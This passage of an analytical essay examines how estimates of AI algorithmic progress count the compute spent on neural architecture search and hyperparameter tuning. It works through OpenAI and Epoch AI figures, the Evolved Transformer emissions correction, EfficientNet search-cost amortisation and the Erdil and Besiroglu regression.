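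The 2016 search is also a point on OpenAI's chart. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018) reproduces the chart's original caption, which describes the appendix as holding "example calculations that went into this graph". The search is one of those calculations, at 22 petaflop/s-days by operation count and 31 by chip time. (A petaflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations.)

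Counting the whole search does not fit well with OpenAI's stated measure, the compute used to train a single model, which OpenAI chose because it seemed the most likely to track how powerful the best models are. By OpenAI's own operation count, training one child model in the search used about 1.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, a third of AlexNet's total. That would have put the search near the bottom of the chart, but the whole search used more than four times as much compute as Xception, the most compute-intensive single image classifier among OpenAI's worked examples. The search also affects OpenAI's doubling time of 3.4 months, which comes from a line fitted to the chart's points.

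Epoch AI lists the same search as a model called "NASv3 (CIFAR-10)", with 2.2 × 10²¹ FLOP of training compute and 800 GPUs. The FLOP figure may come from OpenAI's 22 petaflop/s-days, because the chart's caption rounds one petaflop/s-day to 10²⁰ operations. The entry departs from Epoch AI's own method. *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022) says that the dataset covers only final training runs, since researchers rarely report compute for other runs. In this case the researchers reported enough to estimate the search's compute, and Epoch AI entered the search as if it were a final run.

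Nor does the database treat other searched models in the same way:

- NASNet-A, which came from a search about a fifth as large, has no compute value at all.
- "NAS with base 8 and shared embeddings" has the same publication date as the 2016 search and appears to be the language model from the same paper. Its entry is only 1.0 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, which is far too little to include a search and must be the final run alone.

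The two entries from the 2016 paper therefore differ by a factor of 220,000, and much of that difference is a matter of bookkeeping.

The entry also affects Epoch AI's claim that the number of processors used for training grew more than 20-fold, from 800 GPUs in the 2016 search to 16,384 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 language model. The Llama run used all its processors to train one model, whereas each GPU in the 2016 search trained a different small network.

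Epoch AI's current rules for estimating compute in its database count pretraining and any pretrained model used as a component, but do not mention search or tuning runs. Epoch AI also uses this database for its research on algorithmic progress, according to the *Epoch Database Guide*. If an analyst fitted a curve to the data without removing the 2016 search, the algorithm would look unusually inefficient, because the classifier would have 220 times the compute of ResNet-152, a leading network from a year earlier, without a comparable gain in accuracy.

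OpenAI and Epoch AI count the processing used in the 2016 search as compute, while Hernandez and Brown count the benefit of a later search from the same research programme, which produced EfficientNet-B0, as algorithmic progress.

### The Evolved Transformer and an 88-fold error

Estimates of search compute can also be badly wrong, as a dispute over a language model shows. In 2019, Google researchers used architecture search to find the Evolved Transformer, a transformer variant. *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell et al., 2019) estimated that a single training run of a large transformer emitted 192 pounds of carbon dioxide, and that the same model with architecture search emitted 626,155 pounds (284 tonnes).

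Patterson and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, corrected the estimate to 3.2 tonnes of CO2 equivalent, for 1,360 days of computing on a TPUv2, one of Google's AI chips. The earlier estimate was 88 times too high. Several of them worked at Google, which had run the search and knew how much computing it had used.

Part of the error came from the size of the models. Dividing 626,155 by 192 gives about 3,260, so the estimate in effect assumed that the search emitted as much as 3,260 complete training runs of the large transformer. The Google researchers had ranked their candidates on a small proxy task and enlarged only the winning design. The other part came from the hardware. Strubell and colleagues assumed GPUs in an average data centre, but the search ran on more energy-efficient chips in a more efficient building. Cleaner electricity explains almost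 none of the gap, because Google's data centre emitted 0.431 tonnes per megawatt-hour, close to the American average at the time.

For estimates of algorithmic progress, the proxy-task error is more serious, because counting small candidates as full-size models inflates both FLOP and energy, while chip efficiency affects only energy. The same mistake would be easy to make with image classifiers. If each of the 12,800 child networks in the 2016 search were assumed to use as much compute as a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet, about 10¹⁹ FLOP, the total would be 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly 70 times OpenAI's estimate.

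Strubell and colleagues had to work from published details. Developers can avoid such errors by reporting the compute they used, as *Primer* (2021) does for a later search for efficient language models. It reports 1,145.8 TPUv2-days and estimates emissions of about 2.1 tonnes by scaling the corrected figure for the Evolved Transformer, so readers can easily check the calculation.

Patterson and colleagues also argue that a search is done only once but can benefit many developers. Google released the Evolved Transformer openly, so others can use the design for language modelling without searching again, even though the original search used translation. On an English-to-German translation task, it matched the accuracy of the large transformer with 25% less energy. Patterson and colleagues estimate that using it instead of an ordinary transformer for Meena, a large Google chatbot, saved 48.5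 tonnes of emissions, 15 times the emissions of the search.

The argument is sound within its assumptions, but it measures the saving against a hypothetical run in which Google trained an ordinary transformer to the same quality. Google might instead have settled for a smaller or worse model. Most of the saving also comes from Meena's size, and no one could have known at the time of the search that the architecture would be used for such a large model.

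Among the image classifiers, the case for spreading search compute over later training runs is strongest for the cells. Zoph and colleagues used NASNet-A's cells for object detection as well as classification, and a hand-modified relative of AmoebaNet-A won a public competition for the lowest cost of training on ImageNet. The case is weaker for the network found by the 2016 search, which only matched hand-designed rivals on CIFAR-10. For NASNet, the Google team kept the method but ran a new search instead of reusing that network, so there were few later training runs over which to spread the 2016 search's 22,400 GPU-days.

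## EfficientNet-B0 with its search cost added

Spreading the cost of a search over later training runs makes the most sense for a design that many people went on to train, such as EfficientNet-B0. EfficientNet-B0 is also the only searched network in the record sequence behind the 44-fold estimate, so adding its search cost changes a single entry. Tan and Le (2019) do not report how much compute the search used, so any estimate has to start from MnasNet, an earlier search on which they modelled their own.

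### The two searches behind EfficientNet

*MnasNet* (2018), by Tan, Le and five other Google researchers, describes a search for networks that run fast on phones. The search worked like NASNet's, except that the candidates trained on ImageNet itself, for five epochs each, because the team found that small proxy tasks such as CIFAR-10 worked badly once running time mattered. The team also timed each candidate on a Pixel phone. The reward for a candidate m was

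ACC(m) × [LAT(m) / T]^w, with w = −0.07

where ACC is accuracy, LAT is the time the phone needs for one image and T is the target time. The exponent comes from a rule of thumb. Doubling a network's running time usually raised its accuracy by about 5% in relative terms, and 1.05 × 2^−0.07 is almost exactly 1, so a network that was twice as slow and 5% more accurate earned the same reward.

The controller chose the type of convolution, the filter size, the number of layers and a few other features for each block of the network, which gave about 10¹³ possible designs. The choices for depth and width were small variations on MobileNetV2, a hand-designed network, so humans had already done part of the work. Each search sampled about 8,000 candidates and took 4.5 days on 64 TPUv2 devices. The team then trained the best 15 in full. They kept NASNet's controller, which they describe as inefficient,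 so that any improvement would come from the new set of designs. A method that used less compute might have found equally good networks.

Tan and Le searched the same set of designs for EfficientNet but replaced running time in the reward with operations per image, and set a target of 400 million multiply-adds. The search produced B0, which uses 390 million and reaches 77.1% top-1 accuracy. Tan and Le say that B0 resembles MnasNet. The earlier search had already produced MnasNet-A3, which uses 400 million multiply-adds and reaches 76.7% top-1 accuracy and the same 93.3% top-5 accuracy as B0. The second search therefore gained at most 0.4 points of top-1 accuracy, and part of that may come from B0's training recipe, which added a machine-searched augmentation policy.

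The other search produced a rule for enlarging B0. Tan and Le set

depth = α^φ, width = β^φ, resolution = γ^φ, with α × β² × γ² ≈ 2

where depth multiplies the number of layers, width the number of filters in each layer and resolution the side length of the input image. Doubling the depth doubles the operations per image, while doubling the width or the side length quadruples them, which is why β and γ are squared. Each increase of one in φ then roughly doubles the compute. Tan and Le fixed φ at 1, tried combinations of the three constants in a small grid search, and settled on 1.2, 1.1 and 1.15. They kept these values for the larger networks, B1 to B7. Searching around a large network might have found better values, they note, but would have been prohibitively expensive.

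When Tan and Le enlarged B0 to 1.8 billion multiply-adds by scaling its depth, width and resolution together, it reached 81.1% accuracy, compared with at most 79.1% when they scaled only one of the three.

"EfficientNet: Rethinking Model Scaling for Convolutional Neural Networks" reports the set of designs, the reward, the target and the winning constants. It does not report the number of candidates, the hardware or the running time for either search, or the range and step size of the grid.

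### Estimating the architecture search

If the EfficientNet search was the same size as one MnasNet search, its compute was

8,000 candidates × 5 epochs × 1.23 × 10⁶ images × 0.39 × 10⁹ operations × 3 ≈ 5.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

The number of images is ImageNet's 1.28 million minus the 50,000 that the MnasNet team held back to score candidates. The estimate counts a multiply-add as one operation, as Hernandez and Brown's figures do. Counting it as two gives about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly a quarter of the chip-time estimate for NASNet's search.

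One B0 run to AlexNet-level accuracy takes 6.0 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, so the search equals about 9,600 such runs. The estimate depends on these assumptions:

- **Candidates and epochs.** Tan and Le used MnasNet's set of designs, but they may have sampled more or fewer candidates or trained them for longer.
- **Candidate size.** The average candidate uses as many operations as B0. The reward pulls designs towards the target but tolerates misses. With a target of 75 milliseconds, MnasNet's controller also tried networks faster than 40 and slower than 110.
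- **Image size.** Candidates trained on images 224 pixels wide, the size B0 uses.
- **Backward pass.** The usual factor of three applies.
- **A single search.** The MnasNet paper gives results from at least five differently configured searches, and the EfficientNet project may also have run several.
- **Nothing else counted.** The total leaves out the controller, the scoring of candidates and the full training of finalists. Training 15 finalists for 300 epochs each would add about 12%.

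Any error in the total changes the break-even counts below by the same factor. The grid search is not counted here because B0 is the network before any scaling.

### Spreading the cost over N runs

If N training runs share the cost of the search equally, the gain over AlexNet is

gain(N) = AlexNet cost / (B0 run cost + search cost / N)

or, in units of 10¹⁵ FLOP, 266 / (6.0 + 57,600 / N).

| Runs sharing the search (N) | Search share per run (10¹⁵ FLOP) | Total per run (10¹⁵ FLOP) | Gain over AlexNet |
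|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57,600 | 57,600 | 216-fold loss |
| 100 | 576 | 582 | 2.2-fold loss |
| 1,000 | 58 | 64 | 4.2 |
| 10,000 | 5.8 | 11.8 | 23 |
| 100,000 | 0.6 | 6.6 | 41 |
| No limit | 0 | 6.0 | 44 |

B0 breaks even with another network when its search compute, divided by the number of training runs, equals the compute it saves per run. Against AlexNet, B0 saves 260 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per run, so it breaks even after about 220 runs. Against ShuffleNet v2, the best hand-designed network, it saves only 4.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per run and breaks even after about 12,000 runs.

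The trend includes only record-setting networks, so the 216-fold loss at the top of the table would never appear in it. If the search compute is divided among fewer than 12,000 runs, B0 does not set a record, and ShuffleNet v2 remains the record at 25-fold. Including the search compute can therefore lower the headline figure from 44 to 25 but no further, the same result as deleting B0.

The comparison is also unfair to B0 because it omits the compute used to develop the rival networks. Developing ShuffleNet v2 must have included training networks that were discarded. If that training took D units of compute, the break-even count would fall to (57,600 − D) / 4.8.

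A more serious problem is the unit. N counts runs of four epochs, and anyone who wants a usable B0 trains it for far longer. Xie, Su and colleagues (2022), in *ScaleNet*, used 300 epochs when they retrained EfficientNets. It seems more natural to spread the search in proportion to compute, so that a long run carries more of the cost than a short one:

gain = 44 / (1 + S / T)

Here S is the search compute and T is the total compute of all training runs that use the design. To break even with ShuffleNet v2, T must be about 7.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the compute of 12,000 four-epoch runs or about 160 full runs of 300 epochs. Breaking even with AlexNet takes three full runs. A few busy laboratories could train a network 160 times, so the design could break even without becoming an industry standard, although the count of 12,000 suggests otherwise.

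### Which uses count

N and T both depend on what counts as a use of the search. Neither can be determined from published papers, because most training runs never appear in one, but the sizes of the different types of use are easy to compare.

The largest EfficientNet, B7, uses 37 billion multiply-adds per image, 95 times as many as B0. Training each of the eight networks from B0 to B7 once, for 300 epochs, would take about 8.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, more than the architecture search. If all of that counts towards T, the gain is about 26-fold, slightly more than ShuffleNet v2's, even without counting any training outside Google.

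The larger models also depend on the grid search, so an estimate that includes them should include its compute. The constants Tan and Le chose are all multiples of 0.05. A grid with that step between 1 and 2 has 109 combinations for which α × β² × γ² lies within 0.1 of 2. Training each for 300 epochs at about 0.78 billion multiply-adds per image would take 9.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, more than the architecture search took, and the gain would fall to 16-fold. With five-epoch trials, the grid search would take only about 3% as much compute as the architecture search.

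It is also doubtful that a gain measured at AlexNet's accuracy applies to B7. The alternative is to compare each large model with the network it replaced. B4 reaches 82.9% accuracy with 4.2 billion multiply-adds per image, while SENet needs 42 billion for 82.7%. Over 300 epochs, training B4 instead of SENet saves 4.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so doing this twice saves at least as much compute as the architecture search used. As with Meena, this is a saving only if someone would otherwise have trained SENet.

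Developers often fine-tune a network trained on ImageNet by continuing to train it briefly on their own images. Tan and Le did this on eight datasets and set new records on five. If uses are counted by runs (N), each fine-tuning run counts as a full use. If they are counted by compute (T), fine-tuning hardly matters, because the eight datasets together contain about 244,000 training images, a fifth of ImageNet. Fine-tuning also reuses B0's trained weights, so part of the saving comes from the final training run that produced them, not from the search.

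A trained network uses compute every time it classifies an image, and the MnasNet search was meant to reduce this. B0 needs 3.7 billion fewer multiply-adds per image than ResNet-50 and is slightly more accurate. The compute saved would equal the compute used in the search after about 16 billion images, a number that a popular online service could reach but that is out of range for most laboratories. Compared with a larger ShuffleNet v2, which uses 0.6 billion multiply-adds per image and is 1.7 points less accurate than B0, it would take about 280 billion images.

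Hernandez and Brown deliberately measured training compute because they cared more about what systems could be produced than about the compute needed to run them. Counting inference savings in a measure of training efficiency would therefore mix two quantities. But it also seems wrong to count the whole search as training compute when its main benefit comes during inference. In accounting terms, the search is a joint cost, and any division of it between training and inference is partly arbitrary.

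Xie and colleagues describe EfficientNetV2 and EfficientNet-X as variants of EfficientNet. EfficientNet's scaling rule also works on other networks. Tan and Le enlarged ResNet-50 with a combined rule and reached 78.8% accuracy, compared with 78.1% for the best enlargement in one dimension. Hernandez and Brown used EfficientNet's constants to shrink ResNet-50 by two steps and found that it then reached AlexNet's accuracy with 2.1 times less compute.

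An estimate that divides B0's search compute among the later models that build on it should also count the earlier work B0 built on. B0 took its set of possible designs from MobileNetV2 and its controller method from NASNet. Its augmentation policy, from AutoAugment, and its activation function, the simple formula applied to each layer's output, both came from automated searches. If B0 is assigned a share of the compute from each earlier project, its total search compute grows along with the number of runs that share it.

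### Checks against hardware time and published figures

The 64 devices ran for 4.5 days, or 288 device-days. Each device had to sustain about 4.6 trillion operations per second to perform 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations in that time, counting a multiply-add as two. Xie and colleagues rate one TPUv2 core as about equal to a V100, a GPU with a peak speed of about 15 trillion operations per second. At one-third utilisation, a core would sustain about 5 trillion. A TPUv2 chip has two cores and a standard board carries four chips, but the MnasNet paper does not specify whether a device is a core, a chip or a board.

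Hardware time therefore suggests that the search was two to nine times as large as the operation count, which puts break-even with ShuffleNet v2 at between 26,000 and 100,000 four-epoch runs. Most of the gap may be idle chip time, because mobile networks do little arithmetic for the amount of data they move and so tend to leave large chips underused. The operation count is a better match for Hernandez and Brown's data, which also exclude idle time, but the hardware-time estimate gives no reason to think that the figure of 5.8 × 10¹⁹ is too high.

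Xie and colleagues put MnasNet's search at 91,000 TPU-hours, 13 times more than the MnasNet paper's numbers imply (64 devices × 4.5 days × 24 hours, or about 6,900 device-hours). The larger figure was probably first an estimate in GPU-hours that someone later copied with the wrong unit, although no source confirms this. *FBNet* (Wu, Dai and colleagues, 2018) estimated that its own search took 216 GPU-hours and used 421 times less compute than MnasNet's, which implies about 91,000 GPU-hours for MnasNet. If a device is a full board of eight cores, the speed ratio that Xie and colleagues use converts 6,900 device-hours into about 55,000 GPU-hours, so 91,000 is the right order of magnitude for GPUs.

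Xie and colleagues' table of search costs lists an even larger figure for MnasNet, 211,571 TPU-days, which is 436 times the cost of their own search. They wanted to compare the cost of designing a family of six networks, the largest with 10 billion multiply-adds, so they scaled 91,000 TPU-hours by the total size of the family, a factor of 56. Applying the same factor to the 288 TPU-days in the MnasNet paper gives about 16,000 TPU-days, or 33 times the cost of their search. Taking the table's number as the cost of the MnasNet search would overstate that cost 735-fold, compared with an 88-fold error for the Evolved Transformer.

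The published estimate for EfficientNet's grid search has a different weakness, which is that it relies on an assumed grid. Xie and colleagues assumed that Tan and Le tried every value from 1 to 2 in steps of 0.01, and found 10,285 combinations that satisfy the constraint. Scaling down from about one TPU-day for B4, they estimated a sixth of a TPU-day per training run, or 1,714 TPU-days in total. Training every combination for 300 epochs would take about 9 × 10²¹ FLOP, 160 times as much as the architecture search.

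The estimate depends mostly on the step size. With a step of 0.05, the same method gives 109 combinations and 18 TPU-days. This coarser grid fits better with the constants of 1.2, 1.1 and 1.15 and with Tan and Le's description of the search as small, though a finer grid could also produce round constants. Xie and colleagues mark 1,714 as a lower bound because they leave out the architecture search for B0, but it is probably far too high for the grid search alone.

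### The falling price of search

Search methods changed quickly around the time of EfficientNet. MnasNet trained each of its 8,000 candidates from scratch and then discarded the weights. Weight sharing avoids this by training one large network, a supernet, that contains all the candidates, so candidates with a layer in common share its weights.

The FBNet search chooses one of nine blocks for each of 22 layers, which gives about 10²¹ possible networks. Each block has a probability of being used, and training adjusts these probabilities together with the ordinary weights. To account for speed, Wu and colleagues timed each block once on a phone and added up the times of the blocks in a given network. The search took nine GPU-days and found a network with 74.1% accuracy and 295 million multiply-adds.

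Weight sharing may rank candidates badly, because a block trained as part of thousands of networks may behave differently in the one finally chosen. Several studies had found that such methods did not always beat picking candidates at random. *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?* (2020) tested this with a carefully tuned implementation and found that weight sharing did significantly better than random search on ImageNet, with a wider margin on larger sets of designs. Its low compute use is therefore not simply the result of an ineffective search.

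Cai, Gan and colleagues (2019), in *Once-for-All*, went further. Different phones need different networks, and a conventional search has to start again for each one. The MnasNet team's results show why reuse alone falls short. When they shrank MnasNet-A1 to run in about 22 milliseconds, it scored 64.1%, while networks from a new search for that target scored up to 66.0%. Cai and colleagues instead train a single network from which a developer can cut more than 10¹⁹ smaller ones:

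1. They train the largest version in full.
2. They continue training while sampling versions with smaller filters, then versions with fewer layers, then narrower ones, so that the small networks start from good weights.
3. They measure the accuracy of 16,000 sampled sub-networks and train a small model to predict accuracy from a design.
4. For each new device, they search with the predictor and cut out the winner, which needs no further training.

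The third step takes 40 GPU-hours regardless of the number of devices. Xie and colleagues put the shared training at 1,200 GPU-hours. This method does not fit the distinction between search compute and final-run compute, because the shared training both makes the search possible and produces the weights that developers deploy. A count of final runs would therefore include nearly all of the method's compute.

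| Search | Reported cost | What the cost covers |
|---|---|---|
| NASNet | 2,000 GPU-days | One search on CIFAR-10 |
| MnasNet | 288 TPUv2 device-days | One search on ImageNet |
| FBNet | 9 GPU-days | One search with a supernet |
| Once-for-All | About 52 GPU-days | Shared training and data for the predictor |
| ScaleNet | 485 GPU-days | A base network and scaling rules for a family |

The chips differ, so the table shows the trend only roughly. The ScaleNet figure is higher than the two before it because the supernet also contains much larger networks. Xie and colleagues needed another 280 GPU-days to retrain the chosen networks, so the search still took more than 60% of the total. More efficient methods have made searches for small networks practical, but searches at larger sizes still take substantial compute.

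FBNetV2, a successor to FBNet, includes a network slightly better than B0, with 77.2% accuracy and 0.33 billion multiply-adds. Xie and colleagues put its search at 600 GPU-hours. At 5 trillion operations per second, that is about 5.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in Hernandez and Brown's units, a tenth of the estimate for B0's search. If B0's search had used that much compute, B0 would have matched ShuffleNet v2 in total compute after about 1,100 four-epoch runs, or 15 full ones. B0's amortised gain therefore depends on whether an estimate includes the compute its search used in 2019 or the compute an equivalent search needed soon afterwards. Using the later figure counts the improvement in search methods as algorithmic progress.

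## The Erdil and Besiroglu estimate, which leaves searched models out

Whether EfficientNet-B0 counts as a record depends on how its search compute is divided among later runs. Erdil and Besiroglu avoid this question by excluding every model that involves architecture search. They estimate progress from the remaining models, counting only the compute of each final run. This leaves out the largest uses of search compute, but these models also needed trial runs, which affect the estimate in a less obvious way.

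### The regression

Erdil and Besiroglu extended a dataset that Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020) had compiled for *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*. They report 124 models tested on ImageNet, though it is unclear whether that number includes the models they added. In their own summary of the work, *Revisiting algorithmic progress* (2022), they give the number as "over a hundred". They took at most three of the best models from any one paper and left out re-implementations of older models, whose reported accuracy they considered unreliable.

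The fitted curve predicts a model's top-1 accuracy from two quantities, effective compute (C) and effective data (D):

accuracy ≈ σ(C) × σ(D)

C = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute)

D = 1.783 + 0.019 × (year − 2012) + 0.063 × ln(data)

The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Compute is measured in multiples of AlexNet's 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and data in multiples of ImageNet's 1.28 million images. Because the two factors multiply, a model with little data cannot reach a high accuracy no matter how much compute it uses.

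For AlexNet, both logarithms are zero, so the prediction is σ(0.889) × σ(1.783) = 0.709 × 0.856, or about 61%. AlexNet's actual accuracy was around 63%. Ten times as much compute would raise the prediction to 66.5%. Keeping AlexNet's compute and data but changing the year to 2013 would raise it to 63.4%, through C alone. The study counts this yearly gain as algorithmic progress.

The doubling time follows from the two coefficients in C. A year of algorithmic progress adds 0.159 to C, and a doubling of compute adds 0.154 × ln 2 = 0.107. Algorithmic progress therefore takes 0.107 / 0.159 = 0.67 years, or 8.1 months, to match a doubling of compute. Erdil and Besiroglu report 8.95 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.55 to 25.40. Their figure is higher because it is the mean of a skewed distribution of estimates, obtained by fitting many resampled versions of the dataset.

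Erdil and Besiroglu also say the effective compute budget expands by about 101% a year. The rate comes from natural logarithms, so it means the budget grows by a factor of e^1.01, or about 2.7, each year, rather than doubling.

Erdil and Besiroglu divide the gains between pairs of models among compute, data and algorithms by averaging each one's contribution over the six possible orders of the three factors (its Shapley value).

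| Comparison | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNet-50 | 64.9% | 35.1% | none |
| AlexNet to ResNeXt-101 | 70.6% | 29.3% | none |
| AlexNet to BiT-L | 40.8% | 47.2% | 12.1% |
| AlexNet to ViT-H/14 | 43.7% | 44.4% | 11.9% |
| ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L | 24.9% | 49.8% | 25.4% |

BiT-L and ViT-H/14 are large Google models that trained on far more images than ImageNet contains. Algorithms have the largest share in comparisons that end with the earlier networks, and compute matters more later. In the summary, Erdil and Besiroglu put the overall split at roughly 45% compute, 45% algorithms and 10% data. (The paper's table also lists the total fall in error for each pair, but the entry of 23.7 points for AlexNet to ResNet-50 must be wrong, because the other rows imply 13.8.)

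### What the exclusion changes

The only reason Erdil and Besiroglu give for leaving out searched models is that these models probably have "much different scaling behavior" from other types. Their argument does not involve the compute used in the search. This rule would exclude EfficientNet-B0, the endpoint of Hernandez and Brown's 44-fold estimate. B0 would probably have been missing anyway, since it is the least accurate of the eight EfficientNets and the study allowed only the top three models from a paper.

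The fitted curve can show how unusual these models are. The calculation below assumes 300 epochs of training on ImageNet and a date of May 2019, and counts a multiply-add as two operations, as the AlexNet baseline does. The last column adds the whole estimated search for B0, about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations, to each network's compute.

| Network | Actual accuracy | Predicted from final run | Predicted with search added |
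|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 77.1% | 78.3% | 82.8% |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 82.9% | 80.8% | 82.8% |

When compute includes only final runs, B0 is about one point below the curve and B4 is about two points above it. Neither is a striking outlier, because the curve's typical error at this accuracy is about 1.8 points. B4 uses 11 times as much compute as B0. The curve predicts a gain of 2.5 points from that increase, but the actual gain was 5.8. This fits the claim that searched models scale differently, although the larger gain may be due more to EfficientNet's scaling rule than to its search. A hand-designed family scaled as carefully might gain as much accuracy from the same increase in compute.

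Adding the search compute would put B4 almost exactly on the curve and B0 nearly six points below it. Erdil and Besiroglu leave both models out, so they don't have to decide whether to count it.

If the searched models were added back with only their final-run compute counted, it is hard to tell whether the estimated doubling time would rise or fall. Models that beat the fitted curve in 2018 and 2019 would raise the yearly coefficient, which shortens the doubling time. A family of models that gains more from extra compute would raise the compute coefficient, which lengthens it. A handful of such models among more than a hundred would probably move the result by much less than the width of its confidence interval.

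A later language-model study suggests that removing a class of models mainly makes the estimate less precise. Ho and colleagues, who include Erdil and Besiroglu, refitted their regression without transformers, which made up 103 of their 230 models. The central doubling time rose only from 8.4 to 8.8 months, but the 95% interval widened to between −30.6 and 34.8 months.

The exclusion is more clearly limited as a way to account for search compute. It leaves that compute out of the estimate, along with whatever the search achieved. As written, it also applies only to architecture search. A hand-designed network trained with a machine-searched augmentation policy can stay in the sample, and its extra accuracy counts as algorithmic progress.

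The rule may also remove some very large training runs. Thompson and colleagues cite NoisyStudent, a 2019 classifier that trained for six days on about 1,000 of Google's TPU chips, as an example of growing compute. NoisyStudent is an enlarged EfficientNet, so a strict reading would exclude it.

Erdil and Besiroglu published their data and a notebook that reproduces the results, so rerunning the estimate with the searched models added back should take little work. No one appears to have published such a rerun.

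### How tuning enters the yearly term

The compute estimates follow the method in Epoch AI's guide. An appendix to that guide recommends counting pretraining but not "tweak runs", in which researchers train several versions before settling on one. Its reasons are that the final design matters most for reproducing a result and that papers seldom report the compute used for earlier versions. Both are sensible for a database, but without that compute the regression cannot separate the effect of a better method from the effect of more thorough tuning.

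Suppose that tuning compute does raise accuracy, and that the correct formula for effective compute is

C = α + a·t + b·ln(compute) + g·ln(tuning)

where t is the number of years since 2012 and "compute" still means final-run compute. The coefficient a is the true yearly contribution of algorithms, and g is the effect of tuning. Suppose also that tuning compute follows a trend:

ln(tuning) = k + s·t + r·ln(compute)

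Here s is the yearly growth in tuning for a final run of a given size, and r measures how much tuning grows when the final run grows. Substituting the trend into the formula for C gives

C = (α + g·k) + (a + g·s)·t + (b + g·r)·ln(compute)

A regression without data on tuning estimates the whole of a + g·s as its yearly coefficient. The part g·s is the gain from growing tuning budgets, and it looks exactly like progress in algorithms. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. (The priors that Erdil and Besiroglu use to stabilise the fit pull the coefficients towards zero, so the result would hold only approximately in their case.)

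The bias depends on tuning growing faster than final runs. If every team ran 20 full-size trials, whatever the year, tuning would grow in step with compute, with r = 1 and s = 0. The yearly coefficient would be correct, and the compute coefficient would include the benefit of the trials. If newer methods need fewer trials, as may be true of batch normalisation, s could be negative, and the regression would understate algorithmic progress.

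As a purely hypothetical example, let tuning compute grow tenfold a year at a given size of final run, and let its coefficient be 0.01. That is a weak effect. For a model like AlexNet, ten times as much tuning would add about 0.4 points of accuracy, compared with nearly 6 points for ten times as much final-run compute. Then:

g·s = 0.01 × ln 10 = 0.023

a = 0.159 − 0.023 = 0.136

doubling time = 12 × ln 2 × 0.154 / 0.136 ≈ 9.4 months

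Counting the tuning separately adds 1.3 months to the 8.1-month doubling time from the point estimates. About 14% of the yearly term would come from tuning. In the comparison of AlexNet with ViT-H/14, that would reduce the 44 percentage points credited to algorithms by roughly 5.

No one knows the real values of g and s, and only their product affects the estimate. Tenfold yearly growth for a decade is not believable, but yearly doubling with a coefficient of 0.033 gives the same answer. In the extreme case where tuning compute doubled every year and was worth as much as final-run compute, with a coefficient of 0.154, the doubling time for algorithms would be about 24 months. Schwartz and colleagues observed that gains seem to grow with the logarithm of the number of trials, which supports the form of the equation but doesn't give the coefficient. Experiments that retrain an old network with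 a better-tuned recipe show that recipes affect accuracy.

### Comparison with the study's own uncertainty

A shift of 1.3 months is small next to an interval of 3.55 to 25.40 months, and that interval is fairly rough. Erdil and Besiroglu used 100 resampled datasets for the coefficients. If they did the same for the doubling time, two or three unusual fits determine each end of the interval. They report that 2% to 5% of fits, depending on the model, settle on a different solution that matches the data about equally well.

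However, more data would narrow the interval without removing the tuning bias if the new models also lacked tuning figures. Random errors in the compute estimates also cause a bias that more data would not remove. They tend to pull the compute coefficient towards zero, so that some of compute's effect is attributed to the yearly term, which grows alongside it. This bias is probably slight for models whose compute varies by factors of hundreds or thousands, since Epoch AI found that its two counting methods differed by at most a factor of 1.7 on the models it checked.

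The choice of accuracy target can cut the halving time from 7.7 months to 0.67, a larger effect than tuning has in the hypothetical example.

The sharp drop at the hardest target, 88%, comes from the ceiling that training data puts on accuracy. For a model from 2012 trained on ImageNet alone, σ(D) is 85.6%, so predicted accuracy cannot go higher with any amount of compute. When a target is near the ceiling, raising the ceiling slightly saves a great deal of compute. The ceiling rises over time only through the yearly data coefficient of 0.019, whose interval runs from −0.036 to 0.089. The very fast progress at 88% therefore depends on a trend that is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

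Tuning probably matters more near the accuracy ceiling too, because developers competing for the last few points of accuracy have the strongest reason to run more trials. The regression can't show this because it uses one constant yearly coefficient for every level of accuracy. Erdil and Besiroglu chose a constant rate because they had too few early models to estimate a separate rate for each year, and they warn against concluding that the pace of progress was constant.

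### Other estimates and replies

Two years earlier, Thompson and colleagues had fitted a simpler regression to ImageNet results. They related error rates to the compute of one pass through the network, then added a time trend. Compute explained 43% of the variation and the trend another 12%. The trend implied that three years of better algorithms were equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute, or a doubling about every 11 months. This is close to the later estimate, but it concerns compute per image rather than the compute of a whole training run.

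Thompson and colleagues were cautious about the trend, and suggested that algorithmic improvement "may itself require complementary increases in computing power". Tuning is one case of this problem, since a yearly term cannot separate an idea that needed no extra compute from one that took thousands of trial runs. They also described architecture search as computationally intense, but noted that the compute it required had been falling towards that of ordinary training.

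*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) describes Erdil and Besiroglu's work as extending Hernandez and Brown's analysis to 2022 and finding an even faster rate. Neither study shows that progress sped up after 2019, though this description could suggest it. They use different methods, and the later study excludes the type of network that set the last record in the earlier one. The earlier study's 16-month figure is also well inside the later study's interval.

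For language models, Ho and colleagues kept the yearly term and the limit of three models per paper, but tried around 90 versions of the formula and chose between them by how well each predicted models left out of the fit. Their result of 8.4 months therefore does not depend on one arbitrary formula. The tuning problem remains, however, because none of the inputs they describe measures trial runs. They mention hyperparameter settings as an example of an algorithmic innovation that may stop working at larger scales, so in their accounting a well-tuned setting is part of the algorithm.

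Ho and colleagues are also more cautious than the earlier paper about separating the contributions of compute and algorithms. They point out that researchers have tended to introduce better algorithms and larger runs at the same time, which makes the two hard to separate. Their rate implies a 22,000-fold gain from algorithms between 2014 and 2023, but they don't directly observe a gain that large anywhere in their data.

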